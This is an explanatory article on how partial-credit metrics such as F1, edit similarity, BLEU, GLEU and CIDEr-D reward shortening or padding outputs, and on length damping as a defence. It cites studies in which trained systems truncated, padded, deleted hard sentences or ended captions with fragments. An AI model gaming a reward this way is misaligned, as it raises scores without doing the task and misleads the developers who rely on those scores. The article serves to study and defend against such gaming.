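# Reward hacking by shortening or padding outputs under partial-credit metrics, and length-based damping as a defence

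## How partial credit is computed and why length changes it

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. In systems that produce text, one of its simplest forms is changing the length of the output. Tasks such as translating a sentence or transcribing a page usually come with a reference, a correct or human-written output that developers compare with the model's. A partial-credit metric scores an output by how much of it matches the reference, so a transcription that gets half the page right earns something between zero and full marks. A model tuned or trained on such a score can sometimes raise it without doing the task any better, either by ending its output before the task is complete (truncation) or by adding items or text beyond what the task calls for (over-generation). *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) describes over-generation in a model that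 names emotions, whose answers grew long because every further emotion word was another chance of a match.

One defence is length damping, which multiplies the score by a factor that falls as the output gets longer or shorter than the reference. Another subtracts a length penalty from the reward, regardless of the content score. Which correction a metric needs, if any, depends on how it calculates its score.

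### Why developers train on partial credit

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which ends the output when the model emits it. At every step, the model therefore gives some probability to stopping, and training can raise or lower that probability as it can for any other token.

In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-scoring outputs more probable. Each sampled output is a rollout. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, samples a group of rollouts for the same input and compares them with one another. A rollout with reward r gets the advantage

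advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and the update pushes up the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage, and pushes it down where the advantage is negative. The end-of-sequence token is one of those tokens. If a rollout that stopped early scores above its group, the update makes stopping at that point more likely.

All-or-nothing rewards work badly here because when every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the input provides no signal. If each rollout succeeds with probability p and the group has G members, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), on training models to write programs for graphics chips, calculates that with groups of eight and a success rate of 6%, about 61% of groups provide no signal. In nearly all of these groups, every rollout fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement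 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats such groups as the central problem, since the model has produced no success to learn from. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. But a weaker model fails more problems outright for many reasons, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the missing signal.

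With partial credit, a half-correct output scores higher than an empty one, so rewards within the group differ again and the update has a direction. *POCA* (2026), which concerns models that draw lettering in images, gives this as its reason for preferring a character-by-character score to whole-sentence accuracy. In *AMDKernelVault*, credit for a program that merely compiles raised the usable share of the gradient from near zero to about 44%. The 6% calculation would leave 39% of groups usable without partial credit, so the two figures cannot describe the same conditions. Some schemes need no reference. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) scores a failed attempt by how similar its code is to the code of successful attempts in the same group, so a group with no successes still gets no credit.

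GRPO has no threshold for an adequate output. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that a failed rollout gets a positive advantage whenever it is less bad than the group average, which is common early in training and on hard tasks. Suppose four transcriptions score 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30. The mean is 0.15, the standard deviation is about 0.087, and the last transcription gets an advantage of +1.73. Scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90 would give exactly the same advantages. The update therefore reinforces whatever raised the fourth transcription's score above the others, even if that was a well-placed stop or a page of padding.

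### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an output contains c items, the reference contains a items, and t of them match. The items may be words, labels or facts. Then

precision = t / c

recall = t / a

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2t / (a + c)

Precision is the share of the output that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the output covers. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. It can also be written as 2 × overlap / (output size + reference size), where overlap is the amount of matching content. This form shows the effect of length most clearly, because the output's size appears only once, in the denominator.

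Suppose a reference has 10 items and a model can generate 30 candidates. The model accurately estimates that 4 of them have a 95% chance each of being correct, 6 have a 30% chance each, and the other 20 have a 5% chance each. How many should it list?

| Items listed | Expected matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 surest | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| The 10 surest | 5.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
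| All 30 | 6.6 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows. Precision is highest for the shortest output, but a single 95% item would also score 0.95, so listing the other three does not raise precision. Recall is highest for the longest output. F1 is highest at 10 items, which happens to be the right number, although on average 4.4 of the 10 are wrong.

The formulas determine the effect of adding one item to an output. Suppose the output has c items with t expected matches, and the new item is correct with probability p.

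- Recall goes from t/a to (t + p)/a. It rises whenever p is above zero.
- Precision goes from t/c to (t + p)/(c + 1). It rises only if p exceeds t/c, the current precision.
- F1 goes from 2t/(a + c) to 2(t + p)/(a + c + 1). Cross-multiplying, it rises only if p exceeds t/(a + c), which is half the current F1.

In the example, half the F1 of the four-item list is 0.27, so adding the guesses with a 30% chance of being correct raises the expected F1. Once the list includes all six items, half its F1 is 0.28, so adding the guesses with a 5% chance would not raise it further.

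Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the F1 rule for classifiers, programs that decide which labels apply to an item. If the probabilities are accurate, the best policy is to accept a label when its probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above one half, but it can be much lower. A label with probability 0.1 is accepted if it is the best candidate in its batch. It is rejected if the batch is large and every other label has probability 0.5, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier with no information, which gives every candidate the same probability, does best under F1 by accepting all of them. For example, if 10 of 200 candidates are correct, listing ten at random has an expected F1 of 0.05,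 while listing all 200 has an F1 of 0.095.

So F1 discourages padding only in proportion to how well the model is already doing. On hard inputs, or early in training, even a wild guess can raise the expected score. Lipton and colleagues considered this a practical concern. In tagging medical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, a system that had lost its evidence about the rare terms would maximize F1, averaged over terms, by assigning those terms often.

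During training, a language model samples longer and shorter lists and the update favours whichever scored higher, so the model need not compute such a threshold. The six guesses in the table raise expected F1 only from 0.543 to 0.560, but GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. If half the rollouts in a group stopped at four items, half went on to ten and each scored exactly its expected F1, the longer ones would get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. Real scores scatter widely around their expectations, so the push towards ten items would show only over many groups, but GRPO does not reduce that push just because the gain is small.

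The effect of length also depends on details of the definition. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) computes F1 over the sets of words in the answer and the reference. Taken literally, this means that repeating a word doesn't change the score, since a set holds each word once. *ZeroSearch* (2025) divides by the number of words instead, so repetition lowers the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tests a version in which an answer with no matching word still gets 0.1 if its format is correct. This discourages padding, presumably by accident, because an answer of c words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of 2/(c + 1), which falls below 0.1 when c exceeds 19.

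Experiments with question-answering models that search for their evidence partly support this arithmetic. *A²Search* (2025) trains a model on questions that may have several valid answers. Once at least one answer is right, the reward is (1 − α) + α × F1, where α sets how much the F1 part counts. With α at 0.2, any correct answer guarantees at least 0.8, so precision hardly matters, and the model learned to list many answers. With α at 0.4 it gave a moderate number, and with α at 0.8 it gave close to one. The model and task were the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that the weight on precision controls the length of the list.

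*ZeroSearch* switched to F1 for a related reason. In preliminary runs with an exact-match reward, the model wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. A strict exact-match check would reject these answers because they aren't identical to the reference. Longer answers could earn more reward only if the check accepted any answer containing the reference, so the reward in those runs was probably closer to recall than to exact match.

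Studies disagree on whether training on F1 gives a better model than training on strict exact match. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) trained the same model on each. Under F1, answers were longer, with a mean length of 2.85 against 2.42 early in training, and training was less stable. The model trained on exact match did better on both measures. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), however, F1 gave the best results and exact match the worst, which the paper attributes to the strictness of exact match on open-ended questions. Responses under F1 were also longer in that study, though its length figure covers the whole response and not just the final answer.

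### Scores that align two sequences

Lists ignore order. For a transcription or a translation, order matters, and developers often use edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the reference. Edit similarity converts it into a score:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length

The length in the denominator varies between systems. *POCA* divides by the length of the longer string, as does *DocPO* (2026), which trains models to transcribe documents. *TDM-R1* (2026), on image generation, divides by the length of the reference and replaces any negative result with zero.

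If a model can read only the first 20 characters of a 100-character reference and stops there, its output needs 80 insertions to match the reference, and the similarity is 0.20. If it instead fills the remaining 80 places with characters that match nothing, the output needs 80 substitutions, so the distance is still 80 and the score is still 0.20. Within the reference's length, a wrong guess therefore scores the same as a gap, and any correct guess raises the score. Edit similarity gives a model no credit for leaving out what it cannot read, even though a reader might much prefer a blank to an invented line.

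More generally, adding a word lowers the distance by one if it supplies a missing word, leaves it unchanged if it is a wrong word in place of a missing one, and raises it by one if it is surplus. When the distance is divided by the reference's length, adding a word therefore raises the expected score if the word is more likely to match than to be surplus. A model that is confident of the reference's length should write to that length, but one that is unsure has some reason to stop early, because only surplus words increase the distance.

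The choice of denominator starts to matter once the output is longer than the reference. At 120 characters in the same example, the distance is 100, so dividing by the longer string gives 0.17 and dividing by the reference gives 0. At 1,000 characters, the first formula gives 0.02 and the second gives −8.8, which is clipped to 0 to keep the score between 0 and 1. With clipping, an output slightly too long and one ten times too long can get the same reward, and if every output in the group is clipped to 0, the reward does not favour the shorter ones. Dividing by the longer string keeps a difference between them, though it shrinks as the outputs grow, and a perfect transcription followed by an equal length of rubbish still earns 0.5.

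Some scores go further and charge nothing for padding at any length. The distinction comes from the comparison of gene sequences. A global alignment runs from end to end of both sequences and pays for every gap. A semi-global alignment, as *TrioSeq* (2026) defines it, leaves gaps at the beginning and the end free, which is useful for finding a short sequence inside a long one. *AnySeq/GPU* (2022) gives the same contrast in formulas: the global score comes from the last cell of the comparison table, and the semi-global score from the best cell anywhere in the last row or column. As a search tool this is sensible. As a reward it is an open invitation, because a model can surround the right answer with anything. (If it is the reference's ends that go free, truncation is what costs nothing.)

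Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, describe a reward of this kind that was released with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, for the task of drawing requested words. A text-recognition program reads the image. If ℓ is the length of the requested text and d is its edit distance from what the program reads, the reward is 1 − min(d, ℓ)/ℓ, with d set to zero if the requested text occurs anywhere in the reading. Suppose the request is "open". An image that reads "open late tonight" gets full marks. One that reads "opan" gets 0.75, but "opan late tonight" gets 0, because the extra letters now count as edits and push d above ℓ. Padding therefore carries no penalty once the requested text appears exactly. *Mage-Flow* (2026) uses a similar formula but scores each requested text against the best-matching segment of the image, so text in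 other segments carries no penalty even when the match is inexact.

Zhang and Liu reported that the mean reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92 after training, and the share of images with full marks rose from 0.19 to 0.64. Stray lettering around a correct target wouldn't change either figure, so these results don't show whether the trained model draws any. Any score that only checks whether required content is present has the same limitation. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) describe one part of their document-transcription reward as rewarding recall "at no precision cost", and they add penalties elsewhere to compensate.

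### Short and long outputs with other causes

An output of the wrong length is weak evidence of reward hacking by itself. Translation systems produced short outputs for a different reason, which Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, traced to the way the models build a sentence one word at a time. If such a model puts too high a probability on stopping early, no later step can correct the error, because nothing follows the stop symbol.

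Such a system scores a candidate translation by adding up the logarithms of its word probabilities. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so adding a word can never raise the total, which favours very short translations. In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, the empty translation, which consists of the stop symbol alone, scored −10.1, and the correct translation had already fallen below that by its third step. A narrow search usually prevents the system from choosing the empty translation. Beam search keeps only the k best partial translations at each step, and the empty one initially ranked 622nd, so a beam of 10 discards it but a beam of 1,000 keeps it. On Russian–English translation, they found that widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cut output length from 0.90 to 0.31 of the reference length and left 37.3% of outputs empty. The score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations,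 fell from 24.9 to 3.7.

No reward favoured the short outputs here, and they scored terribly on the metric, whereas reward hacking by truncation raises the score. Adding a constant bonus per word to each candidate's score brought the length back to 1.02 and BLEU to 25.7 at the widest beam. Corrections like this, which go by names such as "length normalization", are easy to confuse with damping a training reward, but they change how the system ranks candidate outputs without changing the trained network. Training is responsible if the length changes between checkpoints under the same search, but a training reward cannot be the cause of a change that appears when developers alter only the search.

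An output can also end because it reaches the maximum number of tokens set by developers, in which case it breaks off with no end-of-sequence token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops these outputs from the update, because a low score would count against correct tokens that came before the cut. The model therefore learns nothing about length from them. A softer option is a penalty that grows as the output nears the limit. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), on document transcription, describes a stricter approach that sets the affected parts of the score to zero, which gives the model a strong signal about length.

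Two competent translators will also produce versions of different lengths without trying to game the metric. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (Way, 2018) cites a study of English-to-French and English-to-Spanish work in which only about half of the changes translators made to machine output corrected real errors. The rest changed wording, order and punctuation, and included adding extra words. A metric that compares everything with a single reference will penalise some of this variation.

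Way reports earlier work with Yifan He on two translation metrics with opposite length biases. METEOR favours outputs longer than the reference, while Translation Edit Rate, which counts edits, favours shorter ones, since more words usually mean more edits. In ordinary evaluation the second bias does little damage, because a concise translator gains only a small bonus. Their warning was about tuning, which adjusts a system's settings towards whatever the metric favours. A system tuned on Translation Edit Rate therefore tends to produce translations that are too terse.

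## Machine translation: tuning on BLEU produced short and overlong sentences

Machine translation researchers ran into the length problem well before reinforcement learning became a standard way to train large language models. Most translation systems at the time were statistical and added up weighted scores from several components, such as a table of phrase translations and a model of fluent English. Developers tuned the weights on sentences with known translations to raise an automatic metric, usually BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed in *Bleu* (2002).

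### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU is a form of precision. It measures the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that occur in a reference translation.

Ordinary precision rewards repetition. *Enhanced Bilingual Evaluation Understudy* (Wołk and Marasek, 2015) gives an example in which the output is the word "the" seven times, and the references are "the cat is on the mat" and "there is a cat on the mat". All seven words occur in a reference, so precision is 7/7. BLEU clips the count of each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs at most twice in a reference, so precision drops to 2/7.

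BLEU does the same for runs of two, three and four words. In the output "the cat is here", two of the three two-word runs, "the cat" and "cat is", match the first reference, so the two-word precision is 2/3. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of their product), so the score is zero if any of them is zero.

Clipping doesn't stop a system from writing only the few words it is sure of. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference,

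brevity penalty = 1 if c > r

brevity penalty = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

For a 10-word output and a 12-word reference, BLEU's brevity penalty is exp(−0.2), or 0.82. It falls to 0.37 for a 6-word output and 0.05 for a 3-word output.

BLEU's brevity penalty damps length on one side only. Long outputs get no separate penalty because surplus words already lower precision. For a 12-word reference, two missing words lower the score about as much as two surplus words. An output consisting of the first 10 words has perfect precision, but the brevity penalty reduces its score to 0.82. An output with all 12 words followed by two that match nothing has 1- to 4-gram precisions of 12/14, 11/13, 10/12 and 9/11, and scores 0.84.

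Padding can raise the BLEU score of an output much shorter than the reference, even if the added words match nothing. The first six words of a 12-word reference score 0.37 on their own. Adding six non-matching words cuts the n-gram precisions to 6/12, 5/11, 4/10 and 3/9 but removes the brevity penalty, so the score rises to 0.42. In a long text with a fixed number of matches, BLEU is roughly proportional to exp(1 − r/c)/c, where c is the output's length and r is the reference's. This value increases until c reaches r. Beyond that length, filler lowers the score, but a perfect 12-word translation followed by 12 words of rubbish still scores 0.46.

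Some later metrics penalise both short and overlong outputs. LEPOR, which Wołk and Marasek also describe, multiplies the score by exp(1 − c/r) when the output length c exceeds the reference length r. It also uses precision and recall.

With several references, developers must also choose which length counts as r. The original BLEU uses the reference whose length is closest to the output's. Suppose the references have 10 and 14 words. A 13-word output is closest to the longer one, so its score is multiplied by 0.93, but an 11-word output is closest to the shorter one and gets no penalty. A later version from NIST, the American standards institute, uses the shortest reference, so its penalty on short outputs gets weaker as references are added.

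### Long sentences offset short ones

Developers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set. They add up the matches, output lengths and reference lengths for all sentences, then apply the brevity penalty once, to the totals. If two references have 10 words each, outputs of 15 and 5 words get no brevity penalty, because the outputs and the references both total 20 words.

In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (2008), Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues described three cases from their own work in which this mattered. In one, the test set mixed newswire and weblogs, and they compared a single system tuned on both genres with two systems, each tuned on one genre.

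| Part of the test set | One mixed system: BLEU (length ratio) | Separate systems: BLEU (length ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 (1.14) | 51.1 (0.98) |
| Weblogs | 16.3 (0.87) | 16.8 (0.95) |
| Both together | 31.5 (0.97) | 30.4 (0.96) |

The separate systems scored higher on each genre but lower on the two combined. The mixed system's translations were too long for newswire, where its words were likely to match the reference translations, and too short for weblogs, where they were not. The extra length on newswire made up for the missing length on weblogs.

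Chiang and colleagues let a Chinese–English system delete whole sentences from its input if tuning favoured it. The system deleted 8.6% of the words in the test set, yet BLEU did not drop significantly, going from 39.3 to 39.1. When they let the system delete individual words, BLEU rose to 40.1. Some of that gain may be real, since some Chinese particles have no English counterpart and the number of matching n-grams also rose. But some probably came from skipping difficult material, which had barely lowered BLEU when the system deleted whole sentences.

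The remaining case was a significance test that replaces one sentence at a time in a baseline's output with another system's translation. If the baseline's output is longer than the reference overall, no single short replacement triggers BLEU's brevity penalty, even though making all the replacements would. For two versions of one system, with length ratios of 1.02 and 0.97, each was significantly better than the other by this test.

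Chiang and colleagues proposed a strict brevity penalty, which counts each output's length only up to the length of its own reference before adding up the totals. The outputs of 15 and 5 words then count as 10 and 5 against a reference total of 20, which gives a penalty of exp(1 − 20/15), or 0.72. With the strict penalty, the sentence-deleting system's score fell from 36.9 to 34.5, and a system tuned on it deleted no sentences from the test set. The tuning also cut word deletion from 7.7% to 5.0%. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) used the strict penalty in a Chinese evaluation campaign and confirmed that it resolved the inconsistency at sentence level.

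The strict version also correlated better with human judgments, averaging 71.9% against 67.1% for BLEU. But Chiang and colleagues had reason to distrust such figures. Another metric they designed, with an adjustable penalty for inserted words, correlated best, at 78.9%, when the penalty was negative and so rewarded spurious words without limit. They attributed this to the small number of systems compared and suggested adding some with absurdly short or long output. A metric can rank ordinary systems much as people do and still fail as soon as someone tunes on it, because the ordinary systems don't exploit its flaws.

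### Sentence-level tuning made translations short

A tuning method that compares individual translations needs a score for each sentence, but BLEU works badly on single sentences. If a translation shares no four-word sequence with the reference, its score is zero even when every word is right. A variant called BLEU+1 avoids this by adding one to both the matches and the total in each precision, so 0/9 becomes 1/10. BLEU+1 leaves the brevity penalty unchanged.

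Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) tunes systems on BLEU+1. In each round, the system lists its best candidate translations for every sentence. PRO draws 5,000 pairs of candidates per sentence from all rounds so far, discards pairs whose scores differ by 0.05 or less, and keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences. It then adjusts the weights so that the system ranks the higher-scoring candidate in each pair above the other.

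Developers knew that systems tuned with PRO produced translations that were too short. The translation toolkit Moses had an option to correct the length by following PRO with a few rounds of minimum error rate training (MERT), an older method that tunes on BLEU over the whole corpus. In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) looked for the cause.

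"Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations" attributes the short outputs partly to smoothing. BLEU+1 adds an extra match when computing precision, which implies an extra word in the reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the reference's real length. The smoothing can also favour short outputs directly. If no four-word run matches, the smoothed four-word precision is 1/10 for a 12-word output and 1/6 for an eight-word output.

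They also blamed scoring each sentence in isolation. If running slightly over the reference's length lowers a sentence's score more than falling slightly short, every sentence will stay a little short, and the score won't reflect the total shortfall. A third possible cause, PRO's way of selecting pairs, had little effect in most of their tests.

Nakov and colleagues tried several changes to the score on Arabic–English translation. "Grounding" subtracts the precision score an output would get with no matches. "Reference + 1" adds one word to the reference's length in the brevity penalty. "Rescaling" lengthens the references if the previous round's output was too short overall. "Unclipping" removes the cap on the brevity penalty, so it becomes a bonus for long outputs. They also replaced BLEU+1 with a corpus-level BLEU, which scores each candidate together with a running record of earlier ones.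 The table gives the length ratio on the tuning sentences, followed by BLEU on the test sentences. NIST has four references per sentence and IWSLT, a set of transcribed talks, has one. The last column swaps IWSLT's tuning and test sets.

| Score used in PRO | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981; 48.45 | 0.958; 26.34 | 0.952; 26.45 |
| BLEU without smoothing | 0.987; 48.58 | 0.970; 26.46 | 0.953; 26.49 |
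| Grounding | 0.986; 48.62 | 0.975; 26.48 | 0.967; 26.75 |
| Reference + 1 | 0.988; 48.65 | 0.987; 26.38 | 0.991; 27.10 |
| Grounding and reference + 1 | 0.992; 48.79 | 0.996; 26.33 | 1.003; 27.07 |
| Rescaling | 0.984; 48.50 | 0.975; 26.39 | 0.972; 26.75 |
| Unclipping | 0.992; 48.81 | 1.024; 25.63 | 1.033; 26.40 |
| Corpus-level BLEU | 1.000; 48.59 | 1.000; 26.20 | 1.000; 26.74 |

There is strong evidence that sentence-level scoring is a cause of the short translations. With corpus-level BLEU, PRO matched the reference length exactly on all three tuning sets. Nakov and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment with MIRA, a tuning method that normally uses a corpus-like score and has no length bias. When they switched MIRA to BLEU+1, its length ratios fell from 1.006, 1.002 and 0.998 to 0.986, 0.983 and 0.974.

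The case that smoothing caused the short translations is weaker than the success of "reference + 1" suggests, because a longer reference in the brevity penalty would lengthen the output whatever had made it short. If smoothing were the cause, removing it should have worked about as well, but on the swapped IWSLT data this raised the length ratio only from 0.952 to 0.953. However, plain BLEU leaves many candidates tied at zero, so PRO had less to learn from in that test.

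The short translations resemble small-scale reward hacking. On all three tuning sets, PRO with BLEU+1 got a higher average sentence-level BLEU than PRO with corpus-level BLEU (46.20 against 45.83 on NIST) but a lower BLEU over the whole corpus (45.65 against 45.83). Tuning improved the kind of score it optimized and lowered the score developers cared about. Corpus BLEU is only a stand-in for translation quality, though, and the study did not ask human judges whether the longer translations were better.

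Unclipping sometimes overcorrected. It helped on NIST, but on IWSLT it produced outputs longer than the references and lowered BLEU by 0.71 points. Adding rescaling and a different smoothing scheme to it produced extremely long translations on NIST and lowered BLEU by seven points. Nakov and colleagues therefore recommended trying several fixes and keeping the one whose length ratio on the tuning set was closest to 1, which assumes that the test sentences need similar proportions.

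### Tuning on long sentences made PRO unstable

In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) tuned with PRO on the longer half of a tuning set, and test BLEU fell by about three points. PRO reached 44.57, against 47.53 for MERT and 47.80 for MIRA on the same sentences. If smoothing had caused the problem, longer sentences should have helped, because adding one to a large count changes it proportionally less.

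In the first round, the better candidates in PRO's pairs averaged 45.2 words and the worse ones 44.6, so PRO shifted the weights towards longer output and overshot. By the third round, the worse candidates averaged 261 words, against about 53 for the references, and their BLEU+1 had dropped from 37.6 to 2.2 on a scale of 100. These overlong translations are the "monsters" of the paper's title. PRO keeps candidates from every round and favours pairs with the largest differences in score, so monsters kept appearing as the worse candidates. The ranker could then learn little except that a decent translation beats a hopeless one, and the weights fluctuated without converging.

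This failure differs from over-generation because no metric rewarded the long outputs. The experiments also suggest that PRO itself was part of the problem. MIRA tuned on BLEU+1 without trouble and scored 47.59, while PRO with MIRA's corpus-like score did even worse than before, scoring 21.35. The 2012 length fix raised PRO's score only to 45.71, and the monsters remained.

Keeping extreme pairs out of training worked. When Nakov and colleagues rejected pairs whose lengths differed by more than five words, BLEU rose to 48.09 and varied far less between runs. Accepting pairs at random also removed the monsters, but on the full tuning set, where monsters had not become dominant, it lowered BLEU slightly, from 47.80 to 47.59. Their preferred default was a cut-off on the length difference, which filters the training examples without changing the score.

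The original idea did work with a fixed version of PRO. In *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, Nakov and Vogel (2017) tuned on different halves of the same data and measured BLEU and the brevity penalty on a separate test set. These are their results with a single reference, where a penalty of 1 means the output was long enough.

| Tuning sentences | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
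|---|---|---|
| Shortest half | 0.894 | 27.44 |
| Random half | 0.941 | 28.96 |
| Middle half | 0.950 | 29.11 |
| Longest half | 0.969 | 29.51 |
| All | 0.934 | 28.88 |

Tuning on the longest half did about as well as adding a word to the reference length, which gave 29.43. With four references the differences were smaller but in the same direction, from 46.38 for the shortest half to 47.47 for the longest. Nakov and Vogel ruled out a closer match in genre as the explanation, because the longest half resembled the test set least. Tuning on the longest half lowered both the weight that discourages extra words and the weight against reordering phrases, so it changed how the system translated as well as how much it wrote.

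The tuning method affects how closely output length follows the tuning sentences. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, compared the number of words per source word in the references and in the output. Across tuning sets, the two correlated at 0.98 for MERT but only 0.44 for PRO. PRO's output was slightly shorter than the reference after tuning on short sentences, and became longer than the reference as the tuning sentences got longer. The score was BLEU+1 throughout, so the direction of a metric's length bias can depend on the tuning data.

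### METEOR, TER and GLEU

As noted earlier, METEOR favours long outputs and Translation Edit Rate favours short ones, which is a risk when tuning on either metric. Much of METEOR's bias comes from its formula, which gives recall more weight than precision. In Wołk and Marasek's version, the main part of the score is 10PR/(R + 9P), where P is precision and R is recall. An output that matches the whole reference and then adds an equal number of wrong words has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and scores 0.91. One that stops halfway with every word correct has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and scores 0.53. A further term, the chunk penalty, lowers the score when the matching words are scattered across many separate chunks. Way traces the bias towards length to differences in this penalty between languages, and reports that fixing it at one value for tuning improved results on METEOR,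 BLEU and Translation Edit Rate.

A metric with a length bias can still be a useful target. He and Way (2009), in *Improving the objective function in minimum error rate training*, found that an English–French system tuned on METEOR scored 0.82 BLEU points higher than one tuned on BLEU itself. METEOR's bias towards longer output may have offset some other bias towards shorter output, but the gain alone doesn't establish that. Other researchers reported pathologically long output from tuning on METEOR, and *Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) added a more balanced version for tuning.

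Google's 2016 neural translation system, GNMT, used a sentence-level score called GLEU as a reinforcement-learning reward. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, calculates precision and recall over the pool, and takes whichever is lower. If t runs match, the output has c runs and the reference has a, then

GLEU = min(t/c, t/a) = t / max(a, c)

Pooling the runs removes the need for smoothing, because a translation with no matching four-word run still gets credit for shorter ones. The formula also treats truncation and padding almost alike. Against a 12-word reference, a translation that gets the first six words right and then stops scores 0.43, and a perfect translation followed by 12 wrong words scores 0.47. But as with edit similarity divided by the length of the longer string, wrong words don't lower the score until the output is as long as the reference, so a model that has run out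 of good guesses can't raise its GLEU score by stopping early.

GNMT also corrected for length during search by dividing each candidate translation's score by a function of its length. Developers often present such corrections as changes to the search, but Murray and Chiang treat them as changes to the model because they regard short output as essentially a modelling problem.

### BLEU as a reward for language models

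Statistical translation systems are now obsolete, but BLEU is again used in training. *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses GRPO to train language models to follow general instructions, with the BLEU score between the model's answer and a reference answer as the reward.

GRPO scores each rollout on its own, so a long answer to one question cannot offset a short answer to another, and the abuse that Chiang and colleagues described does not arise. GRPO is closer to tuning on BLEU+1, but the smoothing should matter less for answers of several hundred words. Adding one turns 1 match out of 9 into 2 out of 10, which nearly doubles the precision, but it turns 30 out of 297 into 31 out of 298, which barely changes it. Monsters are also less dangerous, because GRPO samples a fresh group of outputs for each update and does not carry bad ones over from round to round.

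The brevity penalty has more influence in instruction following than in translation, because a source sentence largely fixes the length of its translation, while an instruction often has good answers of very different lengths. If the reference answer has 300 words, a correct answer of 100 words scores at most exp(−2), or 0.14. Adding 200 words that match nothing in the reference divides the precision by about three but removes the penalty, which raises the score to about 0.33. The reward therefore pushes the model towards the length of the reference, even when the extra text adds nothing useful. Developers could not tell from a rising BLEU score whether answers were improving or only being padded. To detect padding, they would need to track the ratio of output length to reference length across checkpoints, as Nakov and colleagues did for PRO, and have readers judge what the added words contribute.

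## Image captioning: a metric built to resist gaming rewarded unfinished sentences

An image captioning system writes a sentence describing a picture. Since 2016, developers have trained many such systems by reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with several written by people. Its designers expected systems to game it, so they published CIDEr-D, a version designed to be harder to game that includes a correction for length. Systems trained on CIDEr-D still learned to exploit it by ending captions with fragments such as "with a".

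### How CIDEr compares captions

With CIDEr, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write. MS COCO, the standard dataset for the task, has five human captions for each image. CIDEr reduces every word to its stem, so "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish", and lists each caption's n-grams of one to four words. It then gives each n-gram a weight:

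weight = (count in the caption / total n-grams in the caption) × log(number of images / number of images whose references contain the n-gram)

The logarithm gives common phrases very little weight. In a dataset of 100,000 images, it is 6.9 for an n-gram found in the references of 100 images, 0.7 for one found in the references of 50,000, and zero for one found in the references of all 100,000.

The weights form a vector, a list with one number per n-gram. CIDEr compares the caption's vector with each reference's by cosine similarity:

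similarity = sum of (caption weight × reference weight) / (√(sum of caption weights²) × √(sum of reference weights²))

This similarity is 1 if the two captions use the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. CIDEr averages it over the references and the four n-gram sizes. The measure accounts for both precision and recall because unmatched n-grams in either caption increase the denominator.

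With 48 references per image, CIDEr gave the higher score to the caption human judges preferred in 84% of pairs. But CIDEr uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the proportions of words, so a system can raise it by repeating its highest-confidence words. Suppose a caption and its reference each have four equally weighted words and share only "dog". Their single-word similarity is 1/(2 × 2), or 0.25. If the caption uses "dog" four times and the three wrong words once each, the similarity rises to 4/(√19 × 2), or 0.46.

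### Three changes against gaming

Vedantam and colleagues made three changes to produce CIDEr-D. One was to remove stemming, because stemming let a system use the wrong form of a word and still get full credit.

To counter repetition in long captions, they multiplied the similarity by a Gaussian factor:

length factor = exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ = 6

where d is the difference in words between the caption and the reference. The factor is 0.95 for a difference of 2 words, 0.61 for 6 and 0.14 for 12. This is length damping in both directions, unlike BLEU's brevity penalty.

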